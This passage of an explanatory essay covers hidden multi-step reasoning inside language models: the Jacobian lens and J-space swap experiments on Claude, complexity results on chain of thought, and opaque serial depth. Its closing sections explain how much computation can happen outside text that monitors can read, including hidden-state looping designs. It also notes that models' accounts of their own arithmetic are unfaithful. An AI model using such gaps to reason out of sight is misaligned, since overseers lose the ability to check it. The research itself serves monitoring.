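| Pocket calculator | doubtful | yes | no | yes | only through its user |
| Assembly line of programs | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Production system | open | depends on its memory | yes | yes | if its rules allow |
| Forgetful person with paper | yes | open | yes | yes | yes |

If someone enters 4 + 2 on a pocket calculator and then presses × 2, the calculator multiplies the 6 it has stored. But the person chooses the multiplication, so the calculator alone fails the requirement of choice. The person and the calculator together pass, because the person can read the 6 and decide what to do with it. The verdict on the calculator might also change if we looked inside the chip, since many calculators multiply by repeated adding and shifting, and the digits they have reached affect the next step. GWT-4 does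 not specify at what level of detail to look for modules.

Suppose one program recognises the letters in a scanned page, a second translates the text and a third reads it aloud. Each program uses the previous one's result, but the results pass directly from one program to the next, so the system has no shared store and no choice about which program to run. If the programs exchanged results through a shared folder instead, the system would have a store, though perhaps not a limited one, and the order would still be fixed. If the system skipped translation whenever the text was already in English, it would have one choice. The definition leaves open how many such choices a system needs to count as flexible.

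Production systems do best on choice, because one rule can apply only when the result is larger than five and another only when it is smaller. But the three rules given earlier for adding two and comparing with five move from adding to comparing whatever the sum is. So does a person doing that task, who knows the order in advance. GWT-4 concerns a capacity, so a system can have it without exercising it in every task, but a task without a branch can't show whether the result affects the choice.

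It is less clear that a production system has separate processors, because a rule that adds two to a number is not obviously a module that works on its own. Some production systems also have memory with no practical limit, which would remove the bottleneck. If a programmer has to write new rules for each new task, the new sequences of operations come from the programmer.

A person who forgets each step immediately is like Turing's worker, who leaves a note before going away. Without paper, this person can read a 4, add two and say "6", but can't go on to use the 6. They have all the processors the sum requires, but their memory lasts for only one step. With paper, they can read the 6, decide what to do with it, do that and write down the result, for as many steps as the task takes.

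It is harder to say whether the paper counts as a workspace. It keeps the result but does not broadcast it, and it can hold far more than anyone can attend to. Reading brings a few symbols at a time into the person's own workspace, where all the modules can use them, but the person soon loses them. Together, the paper and reading do what the workspace does alone in someone with a normal memory. GWT-4 requires the system to use its workspace for one query after another, but leaves open whether the contents may leave the workspace between queries and return.

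The verdict also depends on whether the forgetful person's paper is part of the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that nobody can draw the border between a language model and the wider system in advance, because it depends on the task, the available tools and other circumstances. It is sensible to give both verdicts here, that the person and the paper together plausibly query modules in succession but the person alone does not.

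Whether the person chooses the next operation also depends on what is written on the paper. If the note contains only "6", the person decides what to do next based on that number and the goal. If someone else has already written out every operation in order, the person still stores and uses each result, but only follows a fixed sequence.

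## Silent multi-step reasoning inside one pass of a language model

A language model sometimes answers a multi-step question without writing down any intermediate steps, whereas Turing's forgetful worker can't continue without a note. For example, to complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, though the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires first inferring an unstated intermediate fact.

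If *f* identifies the animal and *g* gives its number of legs, the answer is *g*(*f*(webs)), which has the same form as adding two to 4 and comparing the result with five. The model produces the answer at the end of one forward pass, so the intermediate result has to pass through the network. The model may identify the spider before the last word of the prompt, at the position of "webs", and attention can then bring that result to later positions. But a later position can use it only in layers above the one that produced it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can follow one another, however long the prompt is.

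### Hops and shortcuts

*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) treats silent reasoning as closed-book question answering, in which the model must supply facts from its training instead of finding them in documents. This makes it hard to tell whether the model has chained any steps. Its training text may mention webs, spiders and their eight legs so often that the model goes directly from "webs" and "legs" to "eight", much as practised people may remember an answer instead of working it out.

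Yang and colleagues posed the question in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), and the title of another of their papers adds "without exploiting shortcuts". *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation, cites both, along with *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024), which explored the limitations of language models on such questions. Suppose a question requires identifying a spider and then recalling how many legs it has. A person who is slow to think of the spider can answer later, but a model has a fixed number of layers. If it identifies the spider in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could look up the number of legs.

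*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, recounts how Lindsey and colleagues traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Dehaene and Naccache point to another finding from that work, that a model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it actually added them. Asking a model whether it thought of an intermediate concept, such as a spider, is therefore not a reliable test of whether it did.

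In the simplest picture of silent chaining, each hop has its own band of layers, with later hops in higher layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines whether this is true for questions with two, three and four hops. It also looks at cases in which a model answers every single-hop question correctly but gets the combined question wrong. Such failures suggest that chaining requires something beyond the individual operations, as does the slowdown that Fan and colleagues found in people. The number of hops in a question that a model can answer is a poor measure of its silent reasoning, because a model that gets a four-hop question right may have covered three of the hops with one familiar association. To find out what the model did, researchers have to look for the intermediate results and change them.

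### Reading words from the middle of the network

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a method for this called the Jacobian lens. For any layer, it produces a list of words that the activity there tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They calculated how a slight nudge to the residual stream, at one position in that layer, would change the stream in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. For small nudges the change is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix called the Jacobian contains the proportions.
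2. They averaged these matrices over many positions in a thousand prompts of ordinary text.
3. To read the stream at that layer, they multiply it by the averaged matrix and then apply the model's normal last step, which gives every token a score.

If *h*_ℓ,*t* is the residual stream in layer ℓ at position *t*, the averaged matrix is

*J*_ℓ = E[ ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t* ],

where E is the average over prompts, over positions *t*, and over positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. The readout is

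lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* is the fixed matrix that turns it into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The averaging separates what the model is generally disposed to say from what it happens to say in one context. Suppose one nudge raises the score for "spider" by 5 in a single prompt and does nothing in the other 999, while another raises it by 1 in all of them. The first nudge has five times the effect in that single prompt, but the average effects across all 1,000 prompts are 0.005 and 1.

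An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*_ℓ and applies the last step directly to a middle layer. This works well near the top of the network but often produces gibberish at lower layers, which encode information differently. A third method, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer, trained to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer rather than the intermediate result, which makes it less useful for studying chains.

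*J-Space* compares the first two methods on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the list shifts towards body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The animal therefore appears before its legs, as a chain requires.

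The method also gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could reproduce almost any activity. But usually only a few are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space as everything they could build by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, no more than 25 in most analyses. They could then split any internal state into a part in the J-space and a remainder.

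### Replacing the spider with an ant

A word in a readout may be only a by-product of the computation. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the residual stream. For example, five units of "spider" and one of "ant" would become one of "spider" and five of "ant", with everything outside those two directions unchanged. When they did this at every position in the spider prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

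They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the intermediate with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top choice on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures are harder to interpret, because a swap would fail if the model had used a shortcut from "webs" to "eight", but also if it had represented the spider in a way the lens does not capture.

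The swap could also succeed by changing the answer directly, with no second step, if the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8" and the one for "ant" a little of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediates or the answers at different depths. If swapping the intermediates worked only because their vectors contained some of the answers' vectors, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model used the intermediate before it had the answer.

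Other kinds of intermediate result behaved the same way. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already in its J-space at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. When the model gave the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before it answered. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

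### Where the causal influence lies

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect the answer, but other activity representing the spider might do so just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that imply the same intermediate in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. They split the result into its J-space part, which typically explained only 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. The table gives the share of 90 two-hop prompts on which each swap produced the answer that fitted the replacement.

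| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The experiment in the last row tests why the remainder has any effect. Later layers might read the new intermediate from the remainder and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. Holding the relevant J-space activity at its original values prevents this, and the effect almost disappears. But holding those values also keeps the original intermediate in the J-space, where it may compete with the new one. The 6% therefore shows that the remainder rarely overrides the J-space, but not that it contributes almost nothing by itself.

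Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them across the widest band reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and it fell less on mathematics problems when the model wrote out its steps. However, the removal also impaired translation, summarising and recalling trivia, which do not obviously require several steps.

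A shared store should also make the same result usable by different operations. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, it gave the capital, language and continent of China instead of those of France. This is good evidence that different operations read a common format, but weaker evidence for a single store. The researchers made the swap at every position and across many layers, so it would also have changed separate copies of the country, as long as they all used the same vector. It therefore doesn't follow that, as Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), argues, the swap would have affected at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy for each kind of question.

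The swap worked less well in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words. It produced the right answer on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

### Who chooses the next operation

The spider question specifies both operations in advance, so replacing the spider with an ant tests whether the model uses the intermediate result, but not whether that result affects which operation comes next.

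A task with two options comes closer to testing this. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching. In the happy version, the lens showed words such as "repeat", and the model chose A. In the sad version, it showed "switch" and "change", and the model chose B. Swapping this content between the two versions reversed both choices. The words in the J-space describe what to do with the previous choice, so changing them plausibly changed the operation. But "switch" might also lead to "B" as directly as "spider" leads to "eight". Settling this would require showing that separate processes carry out repeating and switching.

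A different experiment shows that an intermediate result may enter the J-space only when another operation needs it. The researchers gave the model a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When it merely continued the passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, so some part of it kept track of their length. But no number appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-space. They appeared at more positions when the researchers asked only for the first letter of the number, and the model answered "F". Replacing the forties with the sixties there changed "46" to "65" and "F" to "S". The pattern held over eleven passages.

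The first-letter question requires two steps in sequence, because the model has to find the number before it can find the letter. The experiment also shows that the question determines whether the number enters the J-space, so something in the model must do part of a router's job. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified it. They did find a small group of attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that copy J-space content especially strongly and faithfully. When they switched off these heads, 67% of the top 25 words remained on the list at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads. These heads help distribute J-space content but do not explain how the model selects it.

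Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise a related doubt in the external commentary that Anthropic published with the research. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but say these may not form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what comes in and what happens to it. Some representations might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, for example, with little influence on one another. The J-space would then be a collection of separate channels that happen to look alike through the lens. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues consider the multi-step results some evidence against this, because earlier content clearly shapes later content, but not conclusive evidence. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found separate modules outside the J-space.

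### 21, then 42, then 49

The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 takes more steps than the spider question. Gurnee and colleagues gave it to Opus 4.5 and followed the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, through the layers, which they number from 0 to 100. None of the three was in the J-space in the first third of the network. All three then rose together. 21 became the top word around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

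A strictly serial machine could not start on 49 before it had 42, so one would not expect all three numbers to rise early, as they did. The steps may overlap, as Sackur and Dehaene found in people, or the model may only have detected a calculation and be representing numbers in general. When it counted the characters in a 40-character line, 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty" appeared alongside the correct count.

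The lens shows that the numbers appear in the right order, but not that the model calculates 42 from 21. The researchers checked this with activation patching, which replaces internal activity and measures how the output changes. The layers where each number affected the answer matched those where the lens had shown it. They measured only 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap between 21 and 42 is only about two measurements wide, and its exact size is less clear than the order.

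The distance gives a rough idea of how long a silent chain can be. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace at about layers 38 to 92, which leaves some 21 layers after the first result reaches the top. At eight layers per step, that would allow two or three more steps. This is a guess from a single sum. Easier steps may take fewer layers, a model may do two independent steps at once, and the workspace's limits may differ somewhat between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most.

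The model can also go through such a sequence when the text it is writing does not depend on the result. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to calculate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the lower layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the rest of the word. The calculation and the copying happened in one forward pass, and nothing from the calculation appeared in the text.

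### How much fits into the workspace

To measure capacity, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the residual stream by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the result less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 vectors. Together they explained no more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

Several of the 25 vectors can reflect a single idea. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore tested the model on lists of 80 words, counting a word as present if it was among the top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. Earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived. When the words all belonged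 to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the items. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

These numbers are close to estimates of human working memory, but they probably matter less for chaining. The model can fetch "× 2 + 7" from the prompt as needed, so its workspace has to hold only results it has not written down. In the example sum, it has to hold only one number at a time.

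Gurnee and colleagues also tested how the model deals with uncertainty, by mixing two countries in its input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the vector for the country with

(1 − α) · *e*_B + α · *e*_A,

where *e*_A and *e*_B are the normal input vectors for two countries, and α ranges from 0 to 1. In the lower layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, where the workspace begins, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other at a threshold. Even with a fully ambiguous mixture, the model usually settled on one of them, and which one depended on the sentence.

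This sharp change resembles the ignition that workspace theorists look for in the brain, and it would keep errors from accumulating in the way that von Neumann described. But it occurred in the model's activity as a whole and developed only somewhat faster in the J-space. The researchers also blurred an input rather than the result of an earlier step, so it remains to be tested whether the model turns an uncertain 21 into a definite one before doubling it.

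Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing for a bottleneck by checking whether one content of the workspace interferes with another. The model could hold two concepts at the same position, but it had difficulty silently solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while also representing an unrelated concept, although Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss as moderate. So two contents interfere when one is a chain of steps rather than a concept the model only has to hold.

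A person doing two tasks can delay the second response until the central stage is free. In a single forward pass, the second task can at most move to higher layers, and it fails if no layers remain. Competition in a model should therefore show up mainly as errors, more like the attentional blink than the refractory delay. The interference could come from competition for room in the J-space or for the attention heads that supply the numbers.

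### What a lens made of words can find

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the method finds reportable content by construction, because the lens picks out activity that tends to make the model output a word. He thinks most of the other results are almost as unsurprising. Information that a model can report will naturally also be useful for reasoning, and "broadcast" may mean only that later layers are more likely to use that information. He also points out that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model is about to output, captures much of the same structure.

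Gurnee and colleagues agree that the connection with verbal report is partly built in. The effect on a second operation is not built in, because the lens defines the "spider" vector by its tendency to make the model say "spider", which doesn't require it to change the number of legs from eight to six. Another experiment shows that changing these vectors can affect one task without disrupting another. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one while Claude read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues likewise say that nobody could have predicted this set of effects from the definition.

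However, they accept part of Hoel's argument. A method that searches for activity with a large average effect on the output should find influential vectors, so the J-space had an advantage over the remainder from the start. Hoel also objects mainly to the claim about consciousness. He accepts that the research is interesting as a study of reportable information and its possible use in multi-step reasoning, which is all that matters for chaining. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly considers the J-space significant whether or not it resembles a global workspace. It credits the workspace hypothesis with useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into explanations that came after the results.

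The weak results with numbers are a more specific problem, because arithmetic is the clearest example of a longer chain. In the test with 192 trials, swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the J-space in a way that does not match the vectors for single number words. The successful swaps of line lengths show that numbers can be in the J-space in some tasks, so the first explanation can't hold for every task. But for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the evidence that the J-space carries 21 to the next step is weaker than the sequence of readouts suggests.

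The second explanation reflects a general limit of the method, which has one vector for each token. It can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no single vector for "prompt injection", an attack in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model reads. A concept like "dog" may have several vectors, for different spellings and languages. The number of active vectors can therefore overestimate or underestimate how many concepts the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues describe ways of building vectors for longer phrases and expect others to improve on them.

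The lens also shows words but not how they are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that eight is the number of the spider's legs. In a calculation, the model must represent both the number 21 and the fact that 21 is the number to double. If it stores that fact in a structure that links numbers to their roles, the lens will not show it.

### Repeating the work on open models

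Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's internal activity, so independent checks depend on models whose weights are public. Anthropic released its code for the lens, and Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model as part of the external commentary. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for exploring the insides of models, offers lenses for twelve open models. One of these models, Qwen, answered the spider question without writing any reasoning, and "spiders" was at the top of its J-space.

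The readouts from Qwen and Gemma make it unlikely that the unspoken word "spider" appears only inside Claude. But in both models, researchers only read the word. They didn't replace it with "ant" to see what would happen, so it could be a by-product rather than a step in the reasoning.

Other results are less favourable. Gurnee and colleagues divided the layers into an early, a middle and a late block, partly because J-lens vectors within a block are arranged similarly relative to one another. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel reports that someone else ran a similar analysis on a range of open models, which he stresses was not an exact replication, and found no such sharp division. Gurnee and colleagues had noted that the transition is more gradual in some models and looks sharper when only some of the layers are measured. If the sharp division is absent, that counts against a workspace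 with clear boundaries. The swap results would still hold, because the researchers calculated the vectors for each layer separately.

The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than Claude. This failure need not contradict the results on Claude, since even Haiku 4.5 did worse on the swaps than larger Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have a smaller workspace, a less reliable one or none at all. Repeating the swap on open models of increasing size would help answer this, particularly if the researchers also checked that each model could answer the two single-hop questions separately.

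## What writing a step down and rereading it adds

A model that answers in a single forward pass has to fit the whole chain of operations into its layers. Opus 4.5 managed this with (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, but 49 ranked first only in the final layers, so a longer calculation might not have fitted. If the model writes 21 first, the next pass starts with 21 in its input and can use all its layers for the remaining steps.

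Writing a step down and rereading it gives the model more serial depth, which is the length of the longest run of computations that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. Serial depth can be smaller than the total number of computations. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can happen at once, then two, then one, so the serial depth is only three. In other tasks, most of the steps probably can't be done at the same time. An example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number, and repeating this with the remainder a thousand times.

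### How long a chain can get

Let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. Each layer computes

*h*(ℓ, *t*) = *F*_ℓ[*h*(ℓ − 1, 1), …, *h*(ℓ − 1, *t*)],

where *F*_ℓ is everything the layer does, including attention. The layer can read every earlier position, but only as the layer below left it. Tracing a result back to the input therefore means going down one layer at a time, and from layer 60 it takes 60 steps to reach the tokens. In a model with 60 layers, no chain within one pass is longer than that. A longer prompt only lets the model compute more things side by side.

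Writing a token removes this limit because the token is produced after the last layer and fed back in at the first. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that an ordinary transformer has no other way to pass information from later layers to earlier ones. If the 60-layer model writes 20 tokens, the last of which is its answer, it runs 20 passes. Each token before the answer lets the chain continue through all 60 layers again, so the longest possible chain has 20 × 60 = 1,200 layer steps.

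Few texts come close to this maximum. A pass adds its full 60 steps only if the next pass depends on something the model worked out in the last layer. In "4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42", the model has to calculate the first 21 and the 42, but it can copy the second 21, and the equals signs are easy to predict. Most of the useful depth in such a text probably comes from a few tokens.

### What the theorems prove

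Extra depth helps only with tasks that need it. Complexity theorists can classify tasks by how much the depth of a circuit of simple gates has to grow as the input gets longer. TC0 is the class of problems for which the depth doesn't have to grow at all. The number of gates may grow, but only polynomially (as *n*² or *n*³ does, for example). Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuit may use gates that check whether most of their inputs are on. Adding up a long list of digits and keeping the last digit of the sum is in TC0.

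Transformers are also wide and shallow. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers immediately. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that this limit depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may write before answering, relative to the input length *n*.

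| Tokens written before the answer | For *n* = 1,000, roughly | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC0 |
| in proportion to log *n* | 10 | at most slightly more |
| in proportion to *n* | 1,000 | anything a finite-state machine can do |
| in proportion to *n*² | 1,000,000 | whether a route exists in a network of one-way links |
| any polynomial in *n* | no single figure | exactly the problems a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

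Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. They also say that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

A shell game shows why writing a step for each item of input can help so much. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and a transformer has to say where each cup ends up. A finite-state machine can track the cups, since they have only 120 possible arrangements, but complexity theorists widely conjecture that the problem is outside TC0. If so, any transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail to answer directly once there are enough shuffles. A transformer that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle has to work out only one shuffle at a time.

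Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved something similar for arithmetic with brackets. They used numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, so that each number can be a single token. Their negative result assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class that allows the depth of a circuit to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Nearly everyone in the field believes this, but nobody has proved it. On that assumption, for any fixed number of layers and any width that grows polynomially, some length of expression is too long for the model to answer directly without mistakes. But five layers and a fixed width are enough to write the solution, however long the expression, although the weights may have to differ for different lengths. At each step the model rewrites the expression with one operation done, as in

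(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 → 21 × 2 + 7 → 42 + 7 → 49.

Answering directly is difficult because too little of the calculation can be done in parallel, even though a large model could easily manage the total amount.

These proofs let the precision of the numbers inside the network grow with the logarithm of the length of the text. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the precision, as in real hardware. This tightens the limit on direct answers further, because the equivalent circuits can't use majority gates. They also proved that a transformer whose vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length can, by writing *T* steps, compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can.

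Researchers typically prove the positive results by choosing weights that make the transformer imitate a Turing machine. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the method. The written tokens record the machine's state and what it writes on its tape, and the model adds up all the machine's past movements to work out which square it has reached. The tokens are like the notes that the person in Turing's paper leaves after every step, but the model cannot erase anything, so it has to reconstruct the present state of the tape from a complete history of the changes. With no limit on the number of steps, it can imitate any Turing machine.

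### From the theorems to trained models

The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also had to idealise the transformer. In their construction, an attention head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects and gives none to the rest, whereas real heads mix all positions in varying proportions. A position also can't attend to itself, and the layers use a slightly more general form of the usual normalisation.

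The negative theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. They don't give the length at which a particular model will fail, and a large model could still directly answer every bracketed sum that fits on one line. Opus 4.5 answered one with three operations. The theorems therefore show that for some kinds of question there is a length beyond which a model would need written steps, but not that it needed them for a given question.

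Experiments with small transformers support the part of the theory most open to doubt, that training finds the step-by-step solutions. When Feng and colleagues trained transformers to answer arithmetic, equations and two classic programming problems directly, accuracy mostly stayed below 60%. Models trained on enough worked solutions learned to write their own, and could also handle longer problems than they had trained on. Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough to tell whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, a task that parallelises well. For shuffling, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, models that answered directly needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while models that wrote out the steps succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

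We would expect this pattern if serial depth were the obstacle. But these models learned one task each, from large amounts of artificial data whose written steps were always correct and relevant. A general language model learns from human text, which leaves out many steps, so these results don't show whether it uses a written step.

### Seventeen bits down, a million bits up

A written token gets information back to the bottom of the network, but not much of it. Choosing one of *V* possible tokens conveys at most log₂ *V* bits, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The internal states that the model keeps for each position are far larger. One network that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use as an example has 151,936 tokens, 28 layers, and vectors of 2,048 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, then:

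| What one position provides | Size |
|---|---|
| its token | at most 17.2 bits |
| its vector at one layer | 32,768 bits |
| its vectors at all 28 layers | 917,504 bits |

These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because successive layers repeat much of the same content and, in practice, the system stores only what attention needs from the vectors. Still, the internal states can carry far more information than the token.

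However, information in these states can only move to higher layers. Suppose the 60-layer model works out 21 in layer 45. Later positions can read that state directly, but only from layer 46 on, so they have 15 layers left to finish the calculation. If the model writes 21 down, the next pass has the number from the start and can use all 60 layers. From layer 46 on, it can also read the earlier state, including anything recorded there besides the number.

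The 17 bits a token can carry are enough to record the 21, or the order of five cups, whose 120 arrangements need about 7 bits. Recording the order of a pack of 52 cards takes about 226 bits, or at least 14 tokens. A model following a card shuffle in writing would need that many tokens each time it recorded the whole pack, whereas a single internal vector has room for the order many times over. Writing steps down therefore suits tasks with small intermediate results, such as sums and most everyday reasoning, better than tasks where everything may change at each step.

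Writing a step down also makes the model settle on one result. If it gives 21 a probability of 70% and 22 a probability of 30%, only one of them goes into the text. This produces the clean intermediate result that von Neumann's argument requires, but a wrong number in the text looks as definite as a right one. The stored states may retain traces of the original uncertainty, though later passes can read those traces only in the upper layers.

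### Removing the J-space while the model writes

If a written token can hold an intermediate result, a model that writes out its steps should depend less on its silent workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides some evidence for this. Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-lens vectors from Sonnet 4.5 and, among other tests, gave it grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Its accuracy held up substantially better when it wrote out its steps first than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to carry in the J-space.

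The interpretation is plausible, but the result probably also arose partly because Gurnee and colleagues left intact the vectors for words the model was about to say. The model therefore keeps its vector for 21 when it is about to write "21", but may lose it when it needs 21 as an unwritten step toward 49. The experiment shows that the model can manage without holding unwritten results for long, but not that it can work out each written step without the J-space.

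Answering directly is also harder than answering in writing, because the model has to do the whole problem in very few passes. If it is already near its limit, almost any damage will lower its score. An experiment could control for this by using harder problems in the written condition, so that the undamaged model made equally many mistakes in both. If damage still lowered the score less in the written condition, difficulty would no longer explain the advantage of writing.

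### Depth between readable steps

Serial depth also matters to people who want to monitor a model, because a chain too long for one pass has to go through text they can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore defined opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret. For an ordinary model that writes its reasoning, this is the depth of a single pass, however much it writes. In the 60-layer example, the whole chain can have 1,200 layer steps, but only 60 of them can come between one written token and the next.

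They imagined breaking the network down into gates with at most two inputs and counted the gates along the longest path, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. Adding up 2,048 numbers, for instance, takes 11 levels of such gates. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth came to at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits, since a shallower circuit might compute the same thing. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth of the smallest model, while writing another token lets a chain go through the whole network again.

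Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed more specific rules for what counts as readable, and allowed the gates to do more. They estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the vectors, *S* the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Because the gates differ, this can't be compared with the figures for Gemma 3. Among open models that write their reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have made chains longer mainly by having models write more.

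Under their measure, tokens count as readable if they belong to a vocabulary the model learned from human-made text, even if later training makes the reasoning hard to follow. Developers can therefore work out the depth before they train the model. But a low depth guarantees only that a long chain must pass through tokens, which a reader may not understand.

### Looping hidden states instead of writing

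If a token carries so little information, a model might do better to feed its internal state back directly. Coconut, a method from Meta, uses the hidden state from one pass as the input vector for the next, without choosing a token. A recurrent-depth or looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before choosing each token. In both designs, a result can return to earlier layers without becoming a token, so they resemble the brain's loops more closely than written reasoning does.

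The table compares several designs built from the same 60 layers.

| Design | Longest chain overall | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 20 tokens | 1,200 | 60 |
| Feeds its hidden state back, 20 passes in all | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Runs the 60 layers four times for each of 20 tokens | 4,800 | 240 |
| Answers after one pass over the prompt and some fixed extra tokens | 60 | 60 |

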